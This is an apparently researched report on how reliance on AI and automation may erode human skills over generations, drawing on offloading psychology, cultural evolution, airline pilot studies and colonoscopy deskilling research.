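# How pervasive AI assistance may reshape human cognitive capacities over generations

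## How mental skills are kept, lost and passed on

Cognitive offloading is using something outside the head, such as a note, a map or an AI system, to reduce the mental work of a task. Shopping lists, calculators and satellite navigation each took over a fairly narrow job. With generative AI systems such as ChatGPT and Claude, which produce text, code or images on request, people can now offload a much wider range of tasks, including summarising, analysing, coming up with ideas and making decisions (TIME, 2026). Evan Risko, a psychologist at the University of Waterloo who studies offloading, told TIME that AI is starting to creep into "the things we thought were cognitively ours".

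A person who hands over a task gets less practice at it. If enough people do so for long enough, children may grow up among few adults who can do the task alone, and may see little reason to learn it. Psychology and the study of how culture and genes evolve both bear on whether AI will have this effect, and on which skills. The answer also matters for the control of AI, since people can correct a system's mistakes only if some of them still have the judgment to recognise one.

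### What offloading does for people, and what it costs

Risko and the psychologist Sam Gilbert set out the modern concept in *Cognitive Offloading* (2016). They define it as any physical action that changes a task so that it demands less thought, with or without a device. Tilting your head to look at a rotated picture counts, as does setting a phone reminder. Delegation is the more extreme form, in which the AI does most of the task and the person receives the result. A student delegates by asking a chatbot for a finished essay instead of a hint, which would offload only a little of the work.

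People offload mental work because it usually helps, at least straight away. *Consequences of cognitive offloading* (Grinschgl, Papenmeier and Meyerhoff, 2021) measured both this immediate benefit and the effect on later memory. Participants copied arrangements of 12 pictures from one window on a tablet to another, with only one window visible at a time. They could memorise several pictures at once or offload by repeatedly switching back to look. For half of the 172 students in the first experiment, the model window opened only after a two-second delay, which led them to memorise more at a time. These students did worse at the copying but remembered the arrangements better in a surprise test afterwards.

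Offloading still hurt memory in a second experiment, where participants knew that a test was coming. In a third, however, participants who had to offload as much as possible but knew about the test could almost completely make up for the damage. Intending to learn therefore seems to help memory even when people use the tool. These experiments tested memory for particular pictures after a short laboratory session, which is very different from a surgeon's or a pilot's skill.

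People also tend to offload more than they need to. *Get the unbalance right* reviews studies of reminders, which found that people tend to set more of them than the task requires, and to offload more if an earlier task had allowed it. Low confidence in their own performance seems to be one cause. If less practice also lowers confidence, the habit would partly reinforce itself, though the reminder studies do not establish that less practice has this effect.

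### Deskilling, never-skilling and basic capacities

The worry that AI will make people stupid covers several different losses. Deskilling is losing a skill through lack of practice. Never-skilling is failing to acquire a skill because a tool did the work during training. *Educational Strategies for Clinical Supervision of Artificial Intelligence Use* (Abdulnour, Gin and Boscardin, 2025) applies both terms to doctors, who may lose the ability to reason through a case or may qualify without ever having had it. A different loss would be a decline in a basic cognitive capacity, meaning a general ability, such as working memory (holding information in mind while using it), that people use in almost every skill.

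Skills come from practice. A child who adds by counting on fingers eventually just knows that two and two make four. More complicated skills also become faster and easier with repetition, though the improvement takes longer and varies more between people. When practice stops, performance declines. The meta-analysis *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025) combined 1,344 measurements from 457 reports and estimated that, without use, people lost half of their gains from training after about 6.5 months when measured by accuracy and about 13 months when measured by speed.

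Those figures may not apply directly to AI assistance. They cover skills with a physical component, but mentally demanding skills decay more than physical ones, according to earlier research summarised in *Does using artificial intelligence assistance accelerate skill decay and hinder skill development* (Macnamara, Berber and colleagues, 2024). The estimates would therefore be too optimistic for a skill such as diagnosis. On the other hand, they describe people who had stopped using the skill, whereas a professional with an AI assistant still works every day and stops practising only the parts that the assistant handles.

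This partial disuse can hide the loss of a skill from the person losing it. Someone who has not flown a plane for five years knows that they are rusty. A surgeon who operates every week with an AI assistant sees a run of successful operations and may conclude that nothing has changed, as Macnamara and colleagues point out. Those successes depend on both the surgeon and the assistant. The surgeon's unaided skill, meaning how well they perform without the tool, could be declining the whole time, and only an unaided test would reveal it.

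AI assistance may also keep learners from developing skills in the first place. In 2024, Macnamara and colleagues predicted that trainees who learned a task with a good AI assistant would improve quickly and outperform those who learned without one, but would do worse than them once the assistant was gone. At the time, the researchers knew of no studies on how AI assistants affect their users' skills.

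Across generations, never-skilling is a more serious problem than deskilling. A deskilled adult once had the skill, so refresher training has something to build on, and they may still be able to explain the work to a beginner. Someone who never learned the skill has nothing to refresh and can't teach it to others. To detect deskilling, researchers must test the same people, or at least comparable ones, before and after the tool arrives. To detect never-skilling, they must compare people who trained with the tool to people who trained without it, and the second group gets harder to find as the tool spreads.

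By 2026 there was some evidence as well as predictions. In *Is AI making us stupid?*, a short review in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*, Cash, Kelly and colleagues (2026) conclude that offloading practice to AI will "almost certainly" interfere with learning a skill. They rely on a century of research on practice and on newer studies with AI, chiefly an experiment with high school students and an observational study of endoscopists, the doctors who examine the bowel with a camera. They also stress that the harm depends on how people use the tool. Students who get an explanation, or a suggestion about how to start, still do some of the work that builds the skill.

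The review's conclusions about basic capacities are more hopeful but less certain. They rest on research on "brain training", which finds that people who practise memory or attention exercises get better at those exercises but hardly improve at other tasks. Any gains seem to come from using mental resources more efficiently, not from having more of them. If deliberate exercise barely raises working memory, letting a machine take over some mental work may not lower it much either.

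This inference is reasonable but fairly weak. A capacity that a training programme doesn't change in adults could still respond to conditions that last for years or begin in early childhood. Cash and colleagues themselves mention the best reason for doubt, which is that schooling appears to modestly change basic abilities. If years of school can raise these abilities a little, some other regime might also lower them a little over a similar period. The review leaves open the effects of long-term and early-childhood offloading. Learned skills are therefore at risk, while basic capacities are probably safer, though the evidence for this is indirect.

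Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, is different from losing a skill, though the two are easy to confuse. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* (Greengrass, 2026) describes the two usual forms in medicine: a doctor misses a problem because no alert appeared, or drops a correct judgment because the system advised otherwise. Doctors can make either error with their skills intact, and taking the machine away would end the bias but would not by itself restore a lost skill.

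Automation bias and never-skilling can be hard to tell apart in practice. Abdulnour and colleagues cite a study in which more than a third of advanced medical students missed wrong answers from a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Some of those students may have known enough to spot the error but not checked, while others may not have known enough. A warning to be careful would help only the first group. Never-skilling may also contribute to automation bias, because learners who let AI supply the answers may not learn when to trust it and when to check. Researchers whose work is described by JMIR, a publisher of digital-health research, raise this possibility.

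### How skills reach the next generation

The changes described so far could happen within one lifetime. A loss continues into later generations only if it affects what they inherit. Dual inheritance theory holds that humans inherit both genes and culture, and that each affects the evolution of the other. People receive their genes once, from two parents, but acquire culture, including every learned skill, from many people over many years.

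Researchers classify cultural transmission by who teaches whom, and *Signatures of selection with cultural interference* gives the standard list. Transmission is vertical when it goes from parents to their children, as a first language usually does. It is oblique when it comes from older people other than the parents, as when a teacher shows a class how to do long division. It is horizontal when it goes between peers, as when children learn the rules of a playground game from each other. Professional skills depend heavily on oblique transmission, so they are at risk if the older generation stops practising in front of the younger one, or if beginners ask a machine instead.

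Learners are also selective about whom they copy. A transmission bias is any such preference that makes a behaviour spread faster than its share of the population would predict. One example is conformity, a disproportionate tendency to copy the majority. Another is payoff-biased learning, which means copying people who appear to do better, as when a novice angler buys the same bait as whoever brings home the most fish. *Prestige bias in cultural evolutionary dynamics* calls this success bias and cites examples from fishing, yam growing and hunting. It also describes a tournament between learning strategies in which most of the winners combined copying the successful with learning for themselves.

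Copying successful people is normally sensible, but the learner sees only the results. Suppose a junior analyst notices that the most productive person in the office hands every report to a chatbot. Doing the same is a good decision for the analyst. But the analyst then learns to delegate without learning what the colleague knew before the chatbot arrived, which may be why the reports are good.

Skills depend on surroundings as well as on teachers. Biologists use the term niche construction for the process by which organisms change their environment and so change the conditions in which they and their descendants develop and are selected. The beaver's dam is the standard example. Laland, Matthews and Feldman (2016), in *An introduction to niche construction theory*, note that a dam alters natural selection on many beaver traits, from social behaviour to vulnerability to disease. The dam and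 its lake can also outlast the beavers that made them, so young beavers can inherit a lake as well as genes. The altered environment that one generation leaves to the next is called ecological inheritance.

Humans do the same on a larger scale. A town that moves its shops out to the ring road has built a niche for drivers, and children born there decades later inherit a layout that is hard to use on foot. *Niche construction in the human sciences* describes children as growing up in a world of symbols and artefacts that other people made, which shapes how they learn. Schools, exams and jobs that assume everyone has an AI system to hand could become part of that inheritance. Anyone who wanted to practise a skill without AI would then be working against their surroundings.

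Biologists use the term "niche construction" more strictly, for changes organisms make to their environment that also alter natural selection, meaning which individuals leave more descendants. *Why developmental niche construction is not selective niche construction* distinguishes the conditions that determine reproductive success from the conditions in which the young develop. Claims about AI and the next few decades concern development and learning, so they can hold even if AI has no effect on who has children.

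In *The Niche Construction Perspective*, written jointly by sceptics and an advocate of niche construction theory, the sceptics see no reason to think that the theory yields any prediction that standard evolutionary theory could not. The advocate replies that what matters is whether people working in the standard framework actually make those predictions. Both sides accept that organisms modify their environments, and the argument about AI depends on little more than that.

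### How fast each kind of change can happen

An unpractised skill can fade measurably within weeks or months, so a hospital could in principle detect deskilling within a year of buying an AI system. A training cohort takes years to pass through medical school or an apprenticeship, and never-skilling in a cohort would show only when its members had to work alone. A cultural generation, the time it takes today's learners to become parents and teachers, lasts decades. A profession can look healthy until its older experts retire, even if very few younger people are gaining the same expertise.

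Cultural change is usually much faster than genetic adaptation. The well-known cases in which culture altered human genes, such as the spread of adult milk digestion among dairy farmers, took thousands of years. If AI changes what people can do within the next century, it will almost certainly do so through learning rather than genetic change.

Generative AI has been in wide use only since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, so nobody has yet gone through all of school with a chatbot available. In *A Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition*, Žnidarič, Štrumbelj and Machidon (2026) found 22 recent empirical papers on AI. All were single-time studies, though two included a part that lasted for weeks. The papers also relied disproportionately on self-reports, which are unreliable if people tend not to notice their skills slipping. The review was designed to collect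 harms, so it can't be used to compare them with the benefits.

No study therefore spans a generation, so claims about the long run rest on analogies and mathematical models. The analogies are with older technologies and with skills that populations lost in the past. These cases involve real people and real losses, but a navigation device replaces one skill, while a chatbot can stand in for a great many. The models can simulate a population over any number of generations, but their results apply to real people only to the extent that people learn, copy and forget as the equations assume.

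## Airline pilots: supervising a system that does the flying

Airline pilots have worked with capable automation for decades, long enough for researchers to see how supervising a machine affects people who used to do its job. On a modern airliner, the autopilot moves the controls and the autothrottle sets the engine power. The crew enters the whole route into a flight management computer before departure, and the computer tracks the aeroplane's position and directs it from one waypoint to the next. Pilots spend much of a flight checking that these systems are doing what they should, and have to take over if they aren't.

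### Bainbridge's argument

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, explained why this job is so hard to do well. The paper is mainly about industrial plants, with some examples from the flight deck. Its argument begins with a designer who thinks human operators are unreliable and automates as much of their work as possible. The operator still has to do whatever the designer couldn't work out how to automate, and must also watch the machine and step in when it fails.

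Stepping in takes skill, and the automation has removed the practice that maintains it. An operator who once ran the plant by hand could bring it to a new setting with a few smooth adjustments. After a long period of watching, the same operator may overcorrect and then be unable to tell whether strange readings come from the fault or from the corrections. Knowledge of the plant also becomes harder to recall, because people remember best what they use often. The operator may not even know what the plant has been doing for the last half hour. Bainbridge noted that manual operators would sometimes arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get a feel for it. An operator who takes over in an emergency has no time to do this, and needs more skill than usual because something has already gone wrong.

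If the operator's only job is to watch and call an expert when something looks odd, attention becomes a problem, because people can't concentrate on a display where almost nothing happens for more than about half an hour. The expert would need practice too. An alarm can monitor the system instead, but somebody has to notice when the alarm breaks. Checking the machine's decisions is also difficult, as it is for people who oversee AI systems. If the company installed the machine because it decides faster and better than a person, the person can't verify each decision in real time and can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

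Bainbridge saw that this would get worse with time. The first people to supervise automated plants had run them by hand, and the plants were "riding on their skills", which later generations could not be expected to have. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator if that wasn't possible. Operators get less practice on the job when automation is more reliable, so Bainbridge concluded that the most successful systems may need the most spending on training.

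### How fast unused skills fade

The argument depends on how quickly people lose a skill they don't use. In 1998 Arthur and colleagues combined 189 data points from 53 studies of this question. According to Krakauer's *Competitive and Complementary Tools* (2026), they found almost no loss immediately after training, but a loss of about 1.4 standard deviations after a year without practice. Cognitive skills faded faster than physical ones.

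A standard deviation measures how widely scores are spread. Suppose newly trained people average 70 points on a test, with a standard deviation of 10. A loss of 1.4 standard deviations would lower the average to 56. If the scores follow a bell curve, about 92% of the newly trained people would beat the average person who had gone a year without practice. The figure doesn't measure what share of the skill people lost, since that depends on how much they had gained from training.

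The one-year estimate is probably not very precise. Tatel (2023), in *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay*, points out that earlier reviews relied mainly on gaps of days or weeks. The larger meta-analysis that followed, *Procedural skill retention and decay*, estimated the loss at 0.08 standard deviations a month for accuracy and 0.06 for speed. That is roughly 1 and 0.7 standard deviations over a year, smaller than the 1998 figure but still large. The two estimates are not strictly comparable, since the newer one leaves out purely mental skills, and neither measures the effect of partial disuse on pilots who are in the cockpit every week.

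### What pilots can still do without the automation

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues tested what working pilots could do with the automation off. A 1971 experiment had given them a rough idea of what to expect. Pilots in that experiment trained to proficiency and then did not fly for four months. They could still scan their instruments and handle the controls, but had become much worse at recalling procedures, doing mental calculations and keeping track of where they were.

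In the new study, 16 Boeing 747-400 pilots, who averaged nearly 18,000 hours of flying, flew a NASA simulator. Each had a copilot who carried out routine requests but had been told not to point out problems or suggest solutions. To test hand-flying, the researchers compared three set-ups: full autopilot, manual control with a flight director (a display that tells the pilot which control movements to make), and manual control from the basic instruments alone. Only two of the pilots said they at least sometimes practised flying from the basic instruments alone in their normal work.

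During the arrival and approach, the 16 pilots did not stray from their assigned course, height or speed significantly more often by hand than on autopilot, though a study this small could have missed a moderate difference. They had more trouble when they had to abandon a landing and climb away. They missed 12 of 32 speed targets with the flight director on, but only 2 of 32 with it off. A simple loss of hand-flying skill wouldn't produce that pattern.

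The pilots did worse at navigation. The researchers took away the flight management computer and asked them to find their way by radio beacons, which all 16 had learned to do in training and none still practised. Fifteen tuned the beacon correctly, so they had not forgotten how the equipment worked. But seven misjudged the missed approach point, where a crew that can't see the runway must give up the landing, and six then failed to fly the published heading. Three descended below the minimum height. Only one pilot completed the exercise without a significant error. They struggled to keep track of where they were and what came next. Casner told Inside Science that a pilot without automation has to build that picture and keep updating it, which he called "flat-out intellectual work".

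The researchers also disabled the system that warns of instrument failures and introduced three faults. Nearly everyone noticed that something was wrong, but many did not compare the faulty instrument with the others in the cockpit.

| Fault | Pilots who noticed (of 16) | Checked other instruments | Diagnosed the fault | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altimeter lagging | 16 | 11 | 13 | 12 strayed from their assigned height |
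| Heading indicator wrong | 15 | 10 | 9 | 6 strayed from their assigned heading |
| All airspeed readings wrong | 16 | 15 | 15 | 15 set off the stall warning |

During the airspeed failure, half of the pilots set off the stall warning at most twice, while the other half set it off between 4 and 13 times.

Pilots who supervise navigation every working day may get worse at it because their minds wander. About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots what they were thinking about. When the computer was navigating, they were thinking about something other than the flight 20% of the time, compared with 5% when they navigated themselves. Pilots whose minds wandered more also made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56). Casner and colleagues suggest that these pilots had fallen out of the habit of following along, and so missed the practice that attentive supervision can provide.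 That seems plausible, but inattentive people might also be worse navigators to begin with. The study tested each pilot only once, so Casner and colleagues could only infer a decline from the pilots' thorough early training.

Volz (2018) did measure performance over time, though with beginners. The study looked at flight planning, which pilots increasingly leave to software. Pilots said in interviews that they let the software do the exact calculations but check the answer against their own rough estimate. They thought beginners should learn to do the calculations by hand first, because that is how people learn what a reasonable answer looks like.

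Volz then taught students with no experience of flight planning to calculate headings, times and fuel on a circular slide rule. Forty-six of them completed five sessions over nine weeks. One group used the slide rule throughout, a second switched to an automated version for the middle three sessions, and a third alternated between the two. Between the first and last sessions, the slide-rule group's accuracy fell from 73% to 50% and the automation group's from 78% to 37%. The difference between these drops was only just statistically significant, and the groups' final scores did not differ significantly. However, the automation group found the last session harder, rating its workload 5.7 on a 20-point scale, compared with 2.6 for the slide-rule group.

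The slide-rule group lost most of its accuracy between the first two sessions, so the students probably hadn't learned the method very well. Volz also gave them no feedback on their answers. The experiment suggests that using the automated version is a poor substitute for practising by hand, but it can't show how quickly an experienced pilot would decline.

### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009 an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. According to the French investigators' final report, as covered in AeroSafety World (2012), ice crystals had probably blocked the pitot tubes, the probes that measure airspeed. The speed readings then became wrong, the autopilot and automatic thrust disconnected, and the flight controls switched to a mode with fewer protections against pilot error.

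The captain was on a rest break, so two copilots were in charge. The one at the controls pulled the nose up, and the aeroplane climbed about 3,000 feet and lost speed. It then stalled, meaning its wings met the air at too steep an angle to produce enough lift. A warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but neither copilot recognised the stall. The captain returned to the cockpit and did not recognise it either. The aeroplane hit the water less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected. The original fault had cleared within about a minute, when all three speed displays agreed again.

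Only some of the accident's causes concern skill. Icing of the probes was a known problem. Airbus and Air France had started to modify their aircraft but had not reached this one, and the European regulator had decided against making the change compulsory, according to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*. The stall warning was also confusing. It stopped when the stall deepened and the speed readings became invalid, then started again after the pilot correctly lowered the nose.

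The pilots also made control inputs that destabilised the flight path, and they never connected the missing airspeed readings with the procedure for that failure. The copilot who was monitoring was slow to notice the climb, and the copilot who was flying did too little to correct it. AVweb lists a lack of training in hand-flying at high altitude with unreliable airspeed as an underlying factor.

Krakauer treats accidents in which crews fail to recover the aircraft as the end of a vicious circle, in which pilots who rarely fly by hand lose confidence, rely more on the automation and so get even less practice. This circle may well exist, but Air France 447 is weak evidence for it. If nobody had taught these pilots to hand-fly in the conditions they faced, that part of the problem was never-skilling rather than deskilling. The investigators also had no way to know how the same crew would have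 done with more practice. The accident better illustrates Bainbridge's point about timing, because the automation handed back control just when the aeroplane had become harder to fly and the crew least understood what was happening.

### Making pilots practise

The French investigators issued 41 safety recommendations, several of them on pilot training. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) encouraged airlines in January 2013 to let pilots fly by hand when conditions were suitable. Later that year it issued a rule requiring simulator training by 2019 in full stalls, unreliable airspeed, and manually flown arrivals and departures. The rule was a response not only to Air France 447 but also to a stall accident near Buffalo in 2009, after which Congress had demanded better training. Airline pilots already had to pass regular simulator checks to keep flying.

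Some evidence suggests this would work. In research that Krakauer cites, airline pilots' manual flying skill correlates much more strongly with how recently they have flown by hand than with their total experience. Better pilots may choose to hand-fly more, but the finding fits other studies of practice.

But the type of practice seems to matter a great deal. Eleven of the 16 pilots in the 747 study said they at least sometimes flew with the autopilot off and the flight director on. Casner and colleagues think this probably isn't enough to keep instrument scanning sharp, since pilots can still follow the flight director's guidance instead of working out what to do themselves. More worryingly, pilots who had practised puzzling instrument readings in their airline's regular training did no better on the three faults than those who hadn't. The sample was far too small to rule out a benefit,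 but the researchers suspect that airlines keep rehearsing the same few familiar failures. Bainbridge had anticipated this problem, arguing that nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so training has to teach general strategies for working out what is wrong.

Accident statistics are unlikely to show whether the new training works. Airline accidents are so rare that even a large improvement in pilots' skills might not be visible in the statistics for many years.

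Flying became much safer while automation spread. Engines, weather forecasting, collision warnings and training also improved over the same period, so automation doesn't explain all of the gains, but there is no sign that declining manual skills have cancelled them out. The safety record is compatible with the simulator results. Suppose automation cuts the number of times a crew must take over from 100 per million flights to 10, while lack of practice raises the chance of a fatal mistake each time from 1% to 5%. Accidents would fall from 1 per million flights to 0.5, even though pilots would be five times as likely to make a fatal mistake after taking over. Passengers would be safer on the automated aeroplane, and safer still if its pilots stayed in practice.

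Aviation is unusually well placed to provide that practice. Pilots need a licence and must keep passing tests, so nobody has to rely on them to notice their own decline. Simulators let them rehearse failures that would be too dangerous to stage in the air. The law requires all competing airlines to provide the training, so none can undercut its rivals by dropping it.

The rules also draw on research into forgetting. In the United States, a pilot may still fly alone by sight after almost two years without flying, but loses the right to fly on instruments after six months, because the mental skills it requires fade sooner.

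The industry also learns from its failures as few other industries do. Investigators searched for Air France 447 for nearly two years and recovered its recorders from 3,900 metres under the Atlantic. Officials from Brazil, the United States, Britain, Germany and Senegal took part in the inquiry, and the findings were public. A profession in which people's mistakes stay inside one company, or go unnoticed, has much less evidence to use in designing its tests.

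Even so, regular checks can only maintain what pilots learned at the start. All 16 pilots in the 747 study had practised extensively on basic instruments in their early training, and Casner and colleagues warn that their reassuring hand-flying results may not hold if flying schools cut back that training. Later generations of pilots could then have much less skill to maintain, even if they flew the same aircraft.

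## Endoscopists: detection rates after AI became routine

Casner and colleagues tested each pilot only once, so they had to infer that skills had declined. In colonoscopy, researchers can compare the same doctors' unaided work before and after their clinics adopted an AI system, because clinics routinely record what their doctors find.

During a colonoscopy, an endoscopist guides a flexible camera to the far end of the large bowel and slowly draws it back, looking for growths called polyps. Some polyps are adenomas, which can turn into cancer if they aren't removed. AI detection systems analyse the live video and mark anything that looks like a polyp. The endoscopist decides whether each marked spot is a polyp and what to do about it.

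The usual measure of how well a doctor searches is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Doctors miss about a quarter of all adenomas, according to research cited in *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists* (Altal, Jadallah and colleagues, 2026). Each extra percentage point on the detection rate is associated with a roughly 3% lower risk of a cancer appearing between examinations. The measure is crude because it counts a colonoscopy the same whether the doctor finds one of four adenomas or all four, and because it depends heavily on who the patients are.

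### The Polish study

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI detection in November and December 2021. The centres were taking part in a randomised trial, so the AI was on or off depending on the date. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in about the three months before its introduction with those done on AI-free days in the three months after. They left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after the introduction, to give the doctors time to get used to the AI. All 19 endoscopists had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies each, and they had an average of almost 28 years' experience.

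Before AI was introduced, the doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards, they found them in 145 of 648 patients (22.4%) with the AI off and in 186 of 734 (25.3%) with it on. The fall of 6 percentage points with the AI off has a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it, but its true size is very uncertain.

Romańczyk told Fortune (2025) that the result was a surprise. An expert quoted by Healthcare in Europe (2025) called the study the first real-world clinical evidence of deskilling.

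The fall was very uneven. The published counts give these rates for examinations without AI:

| Centre | Before AI arrived | After AI arrived | Change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.4% | 21.0% | −8.4 |
| 2 | 21.7% | 20.9% | −0.8 |
| 3 | 39.7% | 27.6% | −12.1 |
| 4 | 22.9% | 19.0% | −3.8 |

The fall was also concentrated in a few doctors. The five women's combined rate dropped from 37.5% to 22.4%, which accounts for about two-thirds of the overall fall. The 14 men's rate went from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change small enough to be chance. Budzyń and colleagues mention regression to the mean as a possible reason why rates fell furthest at the best centres, since a centre that had an unusually good autumn would probably do worse in the winter anyway. But regression to the mean should also have raised rates at the two centres that started low, and neither improved.

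The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, found per colonoscopy hardly changed (0.062 before and 0.063 after). The doctors may therefore have been missing mainly small growths, but advanced adenomas are too rare for a study of this size to be conclusive.

### Did AI cause the fall?

The study did not randomise doctors to work with or without AI, and it had no comparison centres without AI, so something else that changed that winter could explain the result.

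The later group of patients included more men, who have more adenomas, but was also slightly younger (a median age of 59, down from 62). The doctors found adenomas in 36% of patients aged 60 or over and 15% of younger ones. Adjusting for age group, sex and reason for referral left the estimated effect almost unchanged. However, the reason for referral was unknown for more than a third of the patients, so the adjustment could have missed a real difference between the groups.

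The change in workload is harder to dismiss. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients off their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. The later patients may have differed from the earlier ones in ways the records don't show, or the doctors may have hurried. Withdrawal time, the time a doctor spends drawing the camera back and inspecting the bowel, would help show whether they hurried, but the researchers didn't have it. The earlier period also fell mostly in autumn and the later one in winter, and without data from previous years nobody can rule out a seasonal pattern.

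The results with AI on give another reason for caution. Budzyń and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised the detection rate by about 8 points. If nothing else had changed, the doctors should have reached roughly 36% with AI. They reached 25%, which is lower than their rate without AI in the autumn, though not significantly so. Something may therefore have lowered detection when AI was on, too. It could have been a factor unrelated to AI, such as the mix of patients or a lack of time. The doctors could also have started to search less carefully whether the system was on or off.

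In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning, Sánchez (2026) concludes that this kind of evidence does not establish how large or lasting the harm is. That seems right. AI probably contributed to the fall in detection rates, but the endoscopist study can't show how much.

### Lost skill or lower vigilance?

Even if AI caused the whole fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. They had decades of experience, and they still did almost half of their examinations in the second period without AI. Skills that people stop using altogether take months to fade by half, so these doctors are unlikely to have forgotten what an adenoma looks like after using their skills less for one winter.

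A change in attention is more plausible. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to the system become less motivated and less focused without it. They cite one experiment in which endoscopists moved their eyes less when AI was on, and another in which doctors reading mammograms detected less when they expected AI support. An endoscopist who has learned to wait for the AI to mark the screen might keep waiting when it is off.

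If so, "deskilling" is the wrong word for it. A missed adenoma harms the patient just as much, but the remedy would be different. Doctors who had stopped searching carefully might recover within days if they saw their own detection rates, without the retraining they would need if they had lost the ability.

van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter with almost the same title as the study, offer a kinder interpretation. They think doctors may be moving their effort elsewhere, for example from scanning every frame to making sure that the camera sees every fold of the bowel. They call this "skill reallocation" and consider it harmless so long as hospitals preserve the abilities that doctors need when the AI fails. The Polish figures don't offer much support for this. If the doctors had put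 their freed attention to good use, one would expect them to find more with AI on than they used to find alone.

### What this could mean for earlier trials

Budzyń and colleagues also conclude that trials may have overstated the benefit of AI detection. These trials compare colonoscopies done with AI to colonoscopies done without it, and treat the ones without it as normal care. If the doctors doing those unaided colonoscopies regularly use AI on other patients, their unaided work may already be worse than it was. Some of the measured benefit would then only offset a decline that using AI had caused.

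A trial in the Polish centres that began after the AI arrived would have found a detection rate of 22.4% without AI and 25.3% with it. This apparent gain of 2.9 points could easily be chance. The AI-assisted rate was 3.1 points lower than the same doctors' rate in the autumn, before the AI arrived.

The argument is sound, but it depends on AI having caused the fall in detection rates. Replying to letters in December 2025, Budzyń, Romańczyk and their colleague Yuichi Mori described the study as a way to generate hypotheses, not to settle them. Future trials could test whether AI causes such a fall quite cheaply, by recording each doctor's detection rate before AI is introduced and checking whether rates in the control group drop below that baseline.

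### Japan and Norway

Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed endoscopists at one Japanese centre from 2021 to 2023. Half of the endoscopy rooms had AI, so doctors worked both with it and without it. The researchers matched 2,356 colonoscopies from each kind of room and tracked how detection changed over time. Doctors who had started with a detection rate of at least 25% kept improving in the rooms without AI, while those who had started lower showed no significant change.

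This result is only partly reassuring. Doctors tend to improve over three years anyway, so ordinary learning could hide a modest loss of skill from AI, and no group worked entirely without AI. *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025), an editorial that welcomed the result, notes that the study covered a single centre, included no beginners and had developers of the AI system on its team.

Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, found that doctors in the Japanese study had detected significantly more large adenomas and invasive cancers in the rooms without AI. They suggest that the system may distract doctors with trivial growths. In *Reply to Henry and East* (2026), the Japanese team gives the figures for cancer as 1.8% without AI and 0.7% with it, or 31 cases against 16. Those percentages don't fit two groups of 2,356 patients,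 and may be shares of all the growths found. Counted per patient, the rates are about 1.3% and 0.7%, a smaller but still notable gap. The team replies that the cancers averaged about 2 centimetres across, too large for AI to make much difference, and that the groups probably differed in some way that the matching didn't account for.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, June 2026) is the closest thing to a replication of the Polish study. The researchers followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after it was taken away. The six experienced doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more in 28.3% of examinations before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards, with no significant change at any point.

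Pedersen and colleagues point out that the two studies tested different things. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. Both results could be correct if working with AI makes doctors less watchful and the effect wears off after they stop using it. That would also fit the idea that the Polish doctors lost vigilance rather than skill. But the Norwegian measure excludes polyps under 5 millimetres, which might be the ones a less watchful doctor misses. Nobody has yet tested this explanation by following the same doctors before they use AI, on AI-free days while they are using it, and after they stop, with the same measure throughout.

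### Trainees

The doctors in the Polish study had learned to find adenomas long before AI could help them. Trainees may learn with AI from the first day. Detection rates seldom improve much after training, so what trainees learn matters for a long time.

Most trials with trainees can't show whether they learn less with AI. Altal and colleagues pooled five randomised trials, four with trainees and one with less experienced but independent endoscopists. With AI, the doctors found adenomas in 46.2% of patients, compared with 38.2% without it. This shows that AI helps beginners while it is on, but it would do so even if they learned nothing from it. Altal and colleagues say the result does not establish that training with AI produces more competent independent endoscopists.

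The trials generally assign patients or working days, rather than trainees, to AI. In *Impact of an artificial intelligence‐aided endoscopic diagnosis system on improving endoscopy quality*, a Japanese trial, six trainees examined 231 patients, and experts repeated each examination to find what the trainees had missed. The trainees missed 25.6% of adenomas with AI and 38.6% without it. Because the trial compared groups of patients, it can't show how a trainee who had always used AI would perform without it.

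In the Norwegian study, seven less experienced doctors did stop using AI after a period with it. Their detection rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3% without it. Once the researchers allowed for differences between the doctors, the final rate was about the same as the first. The doctors had gained well over a year of experience in the meantime, so one might have expected them to improve. But some did very few examinations in the last phase (one did only 14), so the study could easily have missed a lasting gain or loss.

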